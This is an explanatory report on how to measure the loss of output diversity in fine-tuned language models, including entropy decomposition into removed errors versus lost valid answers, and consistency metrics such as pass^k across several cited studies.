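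The distinct n-gram score measures variety in wording and needs only the texts. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat common words and phrases more often, so the score tends to fall with length. Jain and colleagues use a related measure, the share of words in two answers that appear in only one of them. This share can be higher for two wordings of the same answer than for two different answers. In their own examples, a pair of answers naming the same fish in different words scores 0.53, while a pair naming two different African capitals, Cairo and Addis Ababa, in the same sentence pattern scores 0.50.

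Embedding distance comes closer to measuring meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for answers on similar subjects. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the variety score is the average distance over all pairs. The Olmo 3 study used this measure to show that variety of meaning fell while variety of wording held up. But the distance depends on what the embedding model treats as similar. Two sentences that differ only in a name may get similar lists even if one is true and the other false. With stories, the measure can fail to capture the plot. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that models converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve diversity, and it criticises earlier work for relying on word-based and embedding-based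 scores.

Entailment-based measures use a classifier that decides whether one statement follows from another. Two answers are grouped together if each follows from the other, and the evaluator can then compute entropy over the groups. This works well for short factual claims, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should be one answer, but badly for fiction, where no story follows from another, so every story counts as new. A detailed answer also implies a brief one but not the reverse, so differences in length can be counted as differences in content.

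A language model can also act as the judge. Jain and colleagues gave three models the definition of a meaningful difference for each category and asked them whether two answers were equivalent. They compared the models' judgements with the majority view of 11 people on 105 pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.9 or higher, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance and about 0.65 for shared words. On questions with one correct answer, the correlation for embedding distance was only 0.43. The test was small, with 15 pairs per category, and excluded maths because several annotators couldn't follow the solutions. On creative writing, the annotators agreed only 74 per cent of the time, so no automatic score can be very trustworthy there.

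To count different answers, Jain and colleagues put two answers in the same group if a chain of "equivalent" verdicts connects them. If poem A is judged equivalent to B, and B to C, all three count as one answer even when A and C have little in common. This can make a model's output look less varied than it is.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further with DPO and with a reinforcement learning method, the number of functionally different answers held steady or rose. Earlier work had found that token entropy fell during similar training. Jain and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. Their starting model was also already fine-tuned, so most of the narrowing may have happened earlier.

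The Vendi score, due to Friedman and Dieng, turns any measure of similarity into an effective number of distinct outputs. One fills a table with the similarity of every pair of outputs, from 0 to 1, and divides it by the number of outputs. The eigenvalues of that table (numbers that summarise how its rows overlap) add up to one, so they behave like probabilities. The score is e to the power of their entropy, computed with natural logarithms. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

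- If s = 0, they are 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 2.
- If s = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75.
- If s = 0.9, they are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22.
- If s = 1, they are 1 and 0, and the score is 1.

A set of ten outputs, nine identical and one completely different, scores 1.38 because a rare output adds less to the score than a common one. This weighting is sensible for describing a typical user's experience, but the score may barely change when rare valid answers disappear. Any faults in the similarity measure used to calculate the score also affect the result.

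### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

All of these measures apply either to repeated answers to one prompt or to single answers to many prompts, and the two results can disagree. A model might rotate through the same five plots for every story request. Its answers to any one prompt would look reasonably varied, but someone reading its stories on a hundred subjects would keep seeing those five plots. Another model might always give the same story for a given prompt but a new one for each new prompt. Only variety within a prompt is direct evidence of whether the model has lost valid answers to that prompt. Low variety across prompts is more like a house style, though it may still matter a great deal to a publisher or a teacher.

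Both kinds of diversity fell in Kirk and colleagues' controlled study of RLHF, at least for summaries. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following, which is another reason not to assume that a result from one task holds for another.

The variety of next tokens and the variety of finished outputs can also change separately. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured both after each stage of a controlled tuning process and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected them differently. A chart of token entropy therefore can't show which stage made the finished answers more alike.

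### A sampling protocol

Prompts should come from the model's intended use and be sorted by category, with results reported separately for each. About a hundred prompts per category is reasonable. In Jain and colleagues' study, the standard error of GPT-4o's average number of distinct answers out of five was 0.06 with 88 advice prompts, but 0.46 with only 14 random-choice prompts. An error that large makes it hard to detect anything but a big change. Drawing more samples from the same 14 prompts would help only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from differences between prompts.

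The number of samples per prompt limits how many answers one can find. Five samples can show at most five different answers. If the model gives a particular answer 10 per cent of the time, five samples will miss it about 59 per cent of the time, and 32 samples about 3 per cent. Entropy computed from counts comes out too low when samples are few. Sixteen samples cannot give more than 4 bits, even if the model spreads its answers evenly over a hundred options and the true figure is 6.6. Comparing 100 samples from the base model with 20 from the tuned model would therefore make the tuned model look narrower even if it were not. Small samples distort collision probability less, provided that one never compares a sample with itself. Thirty-two samples give 496 pairs of different samples to compare.

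For the main comparison, both models should run at temperature 1 without truncation (such as top-p, which drops the least likely tokens), because this samples from the probabilities that training produced. A second run should use the settings that users will actually have. The first run measures the effect of training and the second measures the variety users will see, and mixing their results is a common mistake. For example, running the tuned model at 0.7 and the base model at 1 makes tuning look more damaging than it was. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee a single answer. At that setting, GPT-4o still gave an average of 1.57 different answers out of five to the factual questions. Raising its temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different views on advice prompts only from 1.08 to 1.24, so a high temperature is not a quick way to check whether missing opinions are still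 there.

The comparison should also be run both with and without a length limit, because tuned models often write longer answers, which affects most of the measures above. For the run with a limit, one can ask both models for answers of the same length, such as one sentence or about 100 words. This is better than cutting long answers off at a fixed point, which may remove the part where they differ. But if Lake and colleagues are right that tuned models gather several views into one long answer, a one-sentence limit forces the model to pick one view and makes it look narrower than it is in use. The run without a limit should therefore count the separate points inside each answer as well as the differences between answers.

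The format of the prompt can matter as much as any of these settings. A tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, while a base model usually gets plain text. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that removing this structure generally makes a tuned model's outputs more varied, so part of the gap in variety between a base model and a tuned one may come from the template. Running the tuned model on the same prompts with and without the template shows how large that part is. If people will only use the model through a chat window, though, the result with the template is the one that matters.

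Finally, the evaluator should read some of the outputs, because a base model that ignores the question and drifts into an advertisement will score as highly varied on every measure here. Labelling about a hundred pairs of outputs by hand as "same" or "different" takes an afternoon and shows whether the automatic score reflects the differences that matter for the task.

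## Separating removed errors from lost valid answers

A tuned model's sampled answers can vary less than the base model's because it dropped errors or because it dropped valid answers. Either change can lower entropy by the same amount, so an evaluator can't tell which happened from the overall drop. The evaluator has to mark each answer as valid or bad and then measure the variety of the valid answers separately.

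### Two models with the same entropy

Suppose a question has three valid answers, A, B and C, and the base model also gives two bad answers, D and E. Two developers tune that model in different ways and get these probabilities:

| Model | A | B | C | D (bad) | E (bad) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.23 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 1.46 |
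| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.46 |

Both tuned models have 0.77 bits less entropy than the base model, so by this measure they are equally narrow. Almost everyone would still prefer the clean model, because it gives no bad answers and keeps A, B and C in roughly the base model's proportions of 3 to 2 to 1. The mixed model is wrong a third of the time and never gives C.

Removing errors can raise entropy. If a base model gives one wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and divides the rest evenly among five valid answers, its entropy is 0.70 bits. If tuning removes the wrong answer and leaves the five valid ones equally likely, entropy rises to 2.32 bits. A model that no longer repeats a common misconception could therefore look more varied than before.

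### Splitting the entropy

Total entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H(Y) = H(V) + P(valid) × H(Y|valid) + P(bad) × H(Y|bad)

Y is the model's answer and V marks whether that answer is valid, so H(V) is the uncertainty about whether the next answer will be valid. H(Y|valid) is the entropy among the valid answers, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and H(Y|bad) is the same for the bad answers. The formula holds for any model because learning whether an answer is valid and then which answer it is gives the same total information as learning the answer in one step.

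The next table shows the split for the same three models and for a narrow model that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

| Model | P(valid) | H(V) | Entropy among valid answers | Entropy among bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 0.95 | 2.23 |
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1.46 | none given | 1.46 |
| Mixed | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | none given | 0.33 |

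The entropy among valid answers is the figure to compare. It is the same for the base model and the clean model, so the clean model has lost only errors. The narrow model is just as free of errors, but its entropy among valid answers has dropped from 1.46 to 0.33 bits. Its total entropy fell by about 1.9 bits, and removing errors alone would have lowered it by 0.77 bits. The other 1.13 bits, about 60 per cent of the fall, are residual narrowing, which is the loss of entropy among valid answers.

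That percentage assumes that the errors are removed before the valid answers narrow. In the reverse order, narrowing accounts for only 0.67 bits and removing the errors accounts for 1.22. Removing the errors first seems better here, since it compares the tuned model with a perfect filter. But the two entropies among valid answers don't depend on the order, so an evaluator should report them along with any percentage.

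Entropy among valid answers can stay the same even when their probabilities change. The clean model gives A 50 per cent of the time and C 17 per cent, and a model with those two percentages swapped would have the same entropy of 1.46 bits. Checking the odds between pairs of valid answers would reveal the swap.

Small samples tend to understate entropy, which can also hide some of the loss. Only about ten of sixteen samples from the base model are valid, while all sixteen from the narrow model are, so the base model's entropy over valid answers tends to be understated more. The remedy is to compare equal numbers of valid answers from each model.

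### Long answers that combine several short ones

The five-answer example assumes that each output contains one answer, but Lake and colleagues argue for the reliability reading using questions where an output can contain several. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from community forums, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" For each question, they drew five answers from the base model Llama 2 7B and five from its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers measured similarity as the share of distinct word stems that two answers to the same question had in common.

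| Model | Helpfulness (controversial / open-ended) | Word overlap (controversial / open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 / 3.08 | 0.17 / 0.11 |
| Base, with example answers in the prompt | 4.00 / 4.34 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| Chat | 4.78 / 4.94 | 0.36 / 0.34 |

The tuned model's answers were much more alike and much more helpful. They were also about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the open-ended ones.

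To check whether useful content had been lost, Lake and colleagues compared each base answer with a Chat answer to the same question. GPT-4 rated how fully the Chat answer covered the base answer's information and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. On the open-ended questions, base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones tended to be well covered. One example asks which medicine to take for a cold. One base answer recommends acetaminophen, another recommends a hot bath and rest, a third warns against antibiotics, and a fourth is a fragment of computer data listing tablets and doses. The tuned model's single long answer covers medicines, rest, fluids and antibiotics but omits the data fragment.

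On the controversial questions, GPT-4 also sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the tuned model gave many more "both" answers and kept to the same stance more consistently across its five samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which the spread of a model's answers matches that of a target population, to Overton pluralism, in which the model presents the whole range of reasonable responses. Both terms come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024).

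How to score this change depends on what counts as an answer. If a base model says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, its stances have 1 bit of entropy, which falls to zero if the tuned model always explains both sides. If an answer is the stance of a whole output, tuning has replaced two valid answers with a new one, but if an answer is an argument, tuning may not have removed any. Counting arguments makes more sense for a person who reads one reply, provided that reply covers the range of views, while a thousand balanced essays are useless to someone who wants a thousand simulated voters.

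The coverage test is decent evidence that Llama 2 Chat lost little of what made the base model's better answers helpful. It is weaker evidence that no valid ideas were lost, because GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the whole base answer, not of the part that the tuned answer left out. A rambling answer with one unusual but correct suggestion would get a low rating, so the loss of that suggestion would look like the removal of an error. Five samples at a temperature of 0.5 would also miss most rare valid answers.

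Their middle row complicates the argument that better answers have to be more similar. It shows the base model, with its weights unchanged, given a prompt containing three example questions and answers. On the controversial questions, prompting produced about 70 per cent of the tuned model's gain in helpfulness but only about a third of its rise in word overlap. On the open-ended questions, it produced about two thirds of the gain and over half of the rise. Prompting therefore achieved most of the improvement without most of the narrowing only on the controversial questions. However, the prompted answers were shorter than the tuned model's, and long answers on the same subject tend to share more words, so length may explain part of the difference in overlap.

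Lake and colleagues then asked whether tuning had added anything new. They gave the base model example answers written by the tuned model and a summary of the answer they wanted it to imitate. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts overlapped with the tuned model's answer by 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 overlap between two answers from the tuned model. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. This supports the idea that tuning selects from what the base model could already write. It doesn't show how good the selection was, since a filter that discards half of the valid answers would also leave only answers that the base model could write. Lake and colleagues found no evidence that tuning systematically suppresses particular viewpoints, but they warn against extending this finding to high-stakes settings. They tested models of up to 7 billion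 parameters, in English.

### Counting different answers that pass a threshold

A user who samples repeatedly may care more about how many different valid answers they get than about how the model distributes its probability. In the five-answer example, five samples contain on average 1.9 different valid answers from the base model, 2.4 from the clean model and 1.2 from the narrow model. Removing errors raises this number because more of the samples are valid, while any remaining narrowing among valid answers lowers it. So even if a tuned model's distribution over valid answers is narrower than its base model's, the same number of samples can still contain more different valid answers.

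Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in real models in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They wrote 108 programming prompts that describe a function's input but leave its purpose open, then sampled 32 programs per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama models. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. They counted two valid programs as the same if they returned identical results on every test input, even if their code differed. Both checks were made by running the programs, so the programming results don't rely on a language model's judgement.

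Preference-tuned models scored 1.29 standard deviations higher than base models on what Shypula and colleagues call effective semantic diversity, which counts only differences among outputs that meet a quality standard. The gap was 1.53 standard deviations on 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model rated quality and similarity. When quality was ignored, the tuned models' stories were far less varied than the base models' stories. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning, by 1.31 standard deviations. According to the researchers, the preference-tuned models still scored higher overall because their extra valid programs more than made up for the duplicates.

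The finding about duplicates is the more secure of the two. For programs, the published formula counts a pair of outputs as fully different if only one is valid. A set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones therefore scores 0.52 out of 1, even though it contains only one distinct usable program, while 32 identical valid programs score zero. Moving from mostly broken programs to a mixture would raise the score even if every working program did the same thing. Comparing only valid programs avoids this problem, as does the formula for stories, which multiplies the quality ratings of the two outputs. The validity standard for programs is also very low, since a function that just returns the length of its input would pass.

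These results favour the reliability reading for someone who can draw only a few samples and the coverage reading for someone who can draw many. With a hundred samples instead of five, the narrow model gives 2.8 of the three valid answers on average, and the base model gives all three. A higher share of valid answers matters less as samples become easier to draw, because the user can discard the invalid ones.

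### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

Karouzos and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to separate the two effects across stages of tuning. They study 13 Olmo 3 models, which comprise the base model and three lines trained from it. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning without first going through supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning. Variety is again the average embedding distance between the answers to a prompt.

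The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The two fully tuned lines ended up about equally narrow by different routes. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different routes to the training data, since the Think models learned from worked answers by only two other models, while the Instruct models had a broader mixture. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from the Think model that had just lost 62 per cent of its variety. Instruct's 38 per cent loss is what remained after this second round of fine-tuning restored part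 of the first loss. The study did not include a version of the base model trained only on the broader mixture.

The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety, but most of them also kept the base model's errors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their single-attempt accuracy was between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, about 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. Because the RL-Zero models barely changed, they provide little evidence on whether narrowing removes errors or valid answers.

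After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved about 66 per cent of HumanEval's short Python problems on a single attempt, up from 1.6 per cent for the base model. The average distance between all its programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, but the distance between its correct programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07. Measuring only total variety would have missed this narrowing among correct programs.

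### How much of the narrowing remains among correct answers

Six of the 15 tasks have answers that a program can check. On these, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance between all 16 answers, then between only the correct ones. They divided the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers and treated the result as the share of narrowing that is not error removal. On GSM8K, for example, the distance between all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. The distance between correct answers fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, so by this measure about 70 per cent of the narrowing was not error removal.

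For the final Think and Instruct models, the shares in the paper's main text don't always match those calculated this way from the distances in its appendix.

| Task | Share persisting, main text | Share persisting, calculated from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions, such as a required format) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 38% | 62–65% |
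| HumanEval (short Python problems) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The text may have averaged over other models, which could explain the smaller mismatches. The MBPP gap is harder to explain that way, and it changes the result from mostly error removal to mostly residual narrowing. A more direct measure of code structure is consistent with the higher figure. Among correct MBPP programs, structural variety fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think and stayed at 0.59 in Instruct.

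HumanEval's low share is based on limited evidence. The base model's accuracy there is 1.6 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 18 per cent in another. If the lower figure is right, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems in at least one of 16 attempts, and the estimate of how varied its correct programs were comes from at most those problems. HumanEval also overlaps with the tuned models' training data by 15 to 30 per cent, so the models may have partly memorised some of their similar solutions. GSM8K and MBPP have almost no such overlap and still show substantial residual narrowing.

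Karouzos and colleagues find that more than half of the variety lost on maths problems was among correct answers, yet in their discussion they call this narrowing "modest". Both descriptions are defensible. On GSM8K, the effective number of different correct answers fell from 1.7 to between 1.3 and 1.6. The change is small because correct solutions to the same school problem were never very different. The loss matters only to someone who wants alternative methods.

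### Problems with the distance method

Embedding distances don't add up the way entropy does, though the two calculations look similar. The average distance over all answers mixes pairs of correct answers, pairs of wrong answers and pairs with one of each. Suppose half of a base model's answers are correct and lie 0.20 apart on average, its wrong answers are all identical, and a correct answer lies 0.15 from a wrong one. The overall average is then 0.125. If tuning removes every error and brings the correct answers to within 0.10 of each other, total variety falls by 0.025 and variety among correct answers falls by 0.10. Dividing the second fall by the first gives a "share" that persists of 400 per cent.

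Something like this appears in the study's data. In CRUXEval, another of the tasks, a model predicts a program's output. The final Instruct model's answers were 0.062 apart overall, but its correct answers were 0.139 apart. Percentages like those in the table are therefore only rough indications. The fall in distance among correct answers, taken alone, is more informative. If the evaluator can sort the answers into distinct types, the entropy split avoids the problem.

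The researchers also had to exclude from each model's average every prompt on which it gave fewer than two correct answers, because measuring the distance between answers requires at least two. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 16 attempts will contain fewer than two correct answers about half the time. The base model's average therefore comes mostly from problems it solves often, while the tuned model's includes harder ones. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, this makes the tuned model look better than it should. Comparing only the prompts on which both models gave at least two correct answers would be fairer.

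Using a single temperature of 0.6 is less of a problem for the overall result than for unlikely valid answers, which that temperature makes even rarer in every model. When Karouzos and colleagues reran the base model at its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1, its variety rose from 0.32 to 0.37, a small difference compared with the loss from tuning. But they didn't rerun the tuned models at that temperature, and both base runs excluded the least likely tokens.

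### What majority voting adds

Karouzos and colleagues also link lost variety to smaller gains from majority voting, which samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent and added 22 to 26 points for the RL-Zero models, but only 0.4 points for Think. They attribute the small gain to sampling 16 nearly identical correct answers, which carry no independent information.

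Most of that gap arose because Think had little room to improve. It was already right 93 per cent of the time, and every model solved between 94 and 97 per cent of these problems at least once in 16 attempts. A fairer comparison uses a set of algebra problems on which two models were both right about 49 per cent of the time. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for a Think model that had to answer without reasoning. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied as the Think model's.

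Even there, voting may have worked because the wrong answers varied, not because the correct solutions did. Correct solutions that use different methods all count towards the same answer, while differing wrong answers split the vote. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, the correct answer will usually win when the errors are spread evenly over six other numbers, but usually lose when they are all the same number. In terms of the entropy split, voting gains depend on the variety among bad answers as well as on the chance of a valid one, so they don't show that valid answers have survived.

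On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, the errors tended to agree, and voting made every model slightly less accurate. The final Think model had lost 79 per cent of the base model's variety, yet its accuracy on a single attempt was 8.6 per cent, compared with the base model's 10. These scores are so low that strict marking may be partly responsible. If they are taken at face value, fine-tuning narrowed the outputs without removing errors, because the tuned models settled on the misconceptions.

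### Stories and contested questions

The distance method only works when answers can be marked as correct, so Karouzos and colleagues couldn't apply it to the tasks where the possible loss of valid answers is most worrying. In story writing, the effective number of different stories out of 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both fully tuned lines, even though variety of wording rose. In comparisons judged by a language model, the tuned models' stories beat the base model's about 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

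The base model's stories were evidently worse, but we don't know how many of the 6.9 were worth having. Tuning has lost nothing if only two were readable, but if five were readable but clumsy, a writer looking for ideas has lost about half of them. To find out, we would have to set a minimum standard for a story and measure variety among the stories that meet it, much as Shypula and colleagues did.

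On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, both lines lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety, and the judge again preferred their answers more than 90 per cent of the time. An automatic measure of contradiction suggested that pairs of Think answers still disagreed slightly on balance (1.04, where 1 is neutral), while pairs of Instruct answers agreed slightly (0.95). Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the Think model was expressing several views or being inconsistent. The contradiction scores are weak evidence, because the difference is small and the measure compares answers sentence by sentence in order, so its score could be wrong for two essays that make the same points in a different order.

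### Turning off the written reasoning

A reasoning model might give similar answers because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section before each answer. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry problems, but variety hardly changed on the maths tasks. On GSM8K, for example, the average distance went from 0.051 to 0.052. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that switching off the reasoning doesn't restore variety on any of the tasks.

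That conclusion holds for maths but is too broad. On three summarisation tasks, the final Think model's variety rose clearly without reasoning:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | How often the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference, with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% / 13% |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% / 50% |
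| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% / 74% |

Quality fell at the same time, so some of the recovered variety is probably bad summaries. We can't tell whether any valid summaries returned without knowing how varied the acceptable ones were.

### Who decides which answers are valid

All of these methods depend on someone's standard of validity, so the same outputs can count as lost valid answers under one standard and removed errors under another. In the five-answer example, suppose another tuned model gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and never gives C. If C is valid, the model has lost a valid answer, and entropy among valid answers has fallen from 1.46 to 0.97 bits. If the evaluator thinks C is too eccentric to count, tuning has removed only errors, and entropy among valid answers has stayed at 0.97 bits.

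For a maths problem this hardly matters, because people agree on the answer. On open questions, researchers often use a language model as the judge, as Lake and colleagues and Shypula and colleagues both did for at least some of their results. This risks circularity. The judge has usually been preference-tuned itself, and if it shares the tuned model's bias towards familiar, well-organised text, it will tend to mark down the same unusual answers that tuning made rare. Their loss will then be counted as the removal of errors. Human raters also seem to favour typical text, so using them instead would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

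The word "reasonable" in the definition of Overton pluralism raises the same difficulty. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and people with different politics will disagree. One alternative is to ask a broad sample of the public. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,208 people in the United States for this purpose.

An evaluator can at least make the standard visible by writing it down before anyone looks at the outputs. The people who apply it shouldn't know which model produced which answer. The standard should set a minimum that each answer must meet rather than rank the answers, because a ranking will always put some valid answers at the bottom. Where reasonable people would draw the line differently, the evaluator can separate valid answers from errors twice, once with a strict standard and once with a lenient one.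 If valid answers disappear under both, the finding of lost coverage doesn't depend on the choice of standard. If they disappear only under the lenient one, the evaluator should read those answers and decide whether the model's users would miss them.

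## Testing whether the narrower model is more reliable

Losing some valid answers may be acceptable if the tuned model also makes fewer mistakes. To count as more reliable, it has to give fewer bad outputs than its base model over many samples. This has to hold on inputs unlike its training data, and when users reword a prompt or change the sampling settings. A fall in entropy is not evidence of any of this, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

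### Succeeding on every attempt

Average accuracy is a poor measure of consistency. Suppose models A and B both succeed on half of their attempts. Model A always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while model B has an even chance on every task. A company could safely give model A the tasks it always completes, but it couldn't depend on model B for any of them.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure called pass^k that separates the two. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For eight attempts, model A scores 50 per cent and model B scores 0.4 per cent. (The better-known pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits users who can pick out the good attempt.)

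If a model succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, it is 56/120, or 47 per cent. Cubing the success rate of 0.8 gives 51 per cent, and this method overestimates pass^k on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the formula is valid only if earlier attempts do not affect later ones. If an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) cancels an order on its first attempt, the tester has to restore the order before the second.

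In the *τ-bench* tasks, a customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything necessary. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25 per cent on all of eight attempts. If it had had the same 61 per cent chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent. So GPT-4o was fairly dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

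More recent models still show large gaps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results for eight attempts at auditing tasks.

| Test | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
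| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 attempts | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would tie on an ordinary leaderboard for the auditing tasks. But GLM-5.2 is right on every attempt for about one task in six, while Kimi K3 gets at least one attempt wrong on every task.

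Which model is more consistent also depends on the kind of task. GPT-6 Astra keeps less than a third of its single-attempt score over eight attempts at auditing, while Claude Opus 5.5 keeps almost two thirds. The order reverses on software engineering. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran both models five times on 100 programming tasks written by engineers from Toptal, the freelance marketplace that employs the researchers. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 9.

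All of these results compare one tuned model with another. They measure reliability directly, which is what a buyer needs, but they can't show whether narrowing made a model more reliable. Testing that requires models that share a starting point and differ in their tuning.

### RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made the first controlled comparison of this kind. Starting from LLaMA 7B, they compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF applied to the supervised model. They also tested best-of-16, which draws 16 answers from the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

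The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles, which were unfamiliar to them. The instruction-following models were tested on an easier unfamiliar set, a public collection of varied instructions, and a harder one, prompts with several steps that built on each other. RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every set. But on news articles and the easier instructions, both methods lost about the same amount of quality compared with familiar inputs, so RLHF gave better answers without being clearly more robust. On the multi-step prompts, RLHF lost much less quality than supervised fine-tuning.

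To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the supervised ones, as measured by both wording and embedding distance. For summaries of different posts, the gap between RLHF and supervised was much smaller. An entailment-based measure showed no meaningful difference. The tests on instruction following didn't either, and Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their measures don't work well on long answers.

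The RLHF model's clearest gain in robustness and its clear narrowing appeared on different tasks. The gain was on multi-step instructions, where the researchers found no narrowing. Its outputs narrowed on summaries, but it was no more robust there. Even if both had appeared on the same task, they could have had a common cause. RLHF trains the model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, which could have made its answers both better and more alike. So the study shows a correlation across methods but doesn't show that narrowing causes reliability.

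In an experiment that comes closer to a causal test, Kirk and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty to see whether they could trade some quality for more variety. Quality fell as they expected, but the variety of answers to each prompt fell too. The optimum formula predicts the opposite, since a heavier penalty should pull the model toward the more varied supervised model. Perhaps training stopped short of the optimum. Whatever the cause, the result shows that narrowing doesn't reliably improve outputs.

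The best-of-16 results also complicate the causal claim. On summaries, best-of-16 beat RLHF, and its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the supervised model's by the wording and embedding measures. Better summaries evidently didn't require less variety across posts, although best-of-16 has to generate 16 answers for every one it returns. On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16.

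These experiments also leave out the failures that matter most in some jobs. A model with a 60 per cent win rate could lose the other comparisons by a little or by giving dangerous advice, so an evaluator who cares about bad outputs has to count them.

### Why sampling settings matter less after tuning

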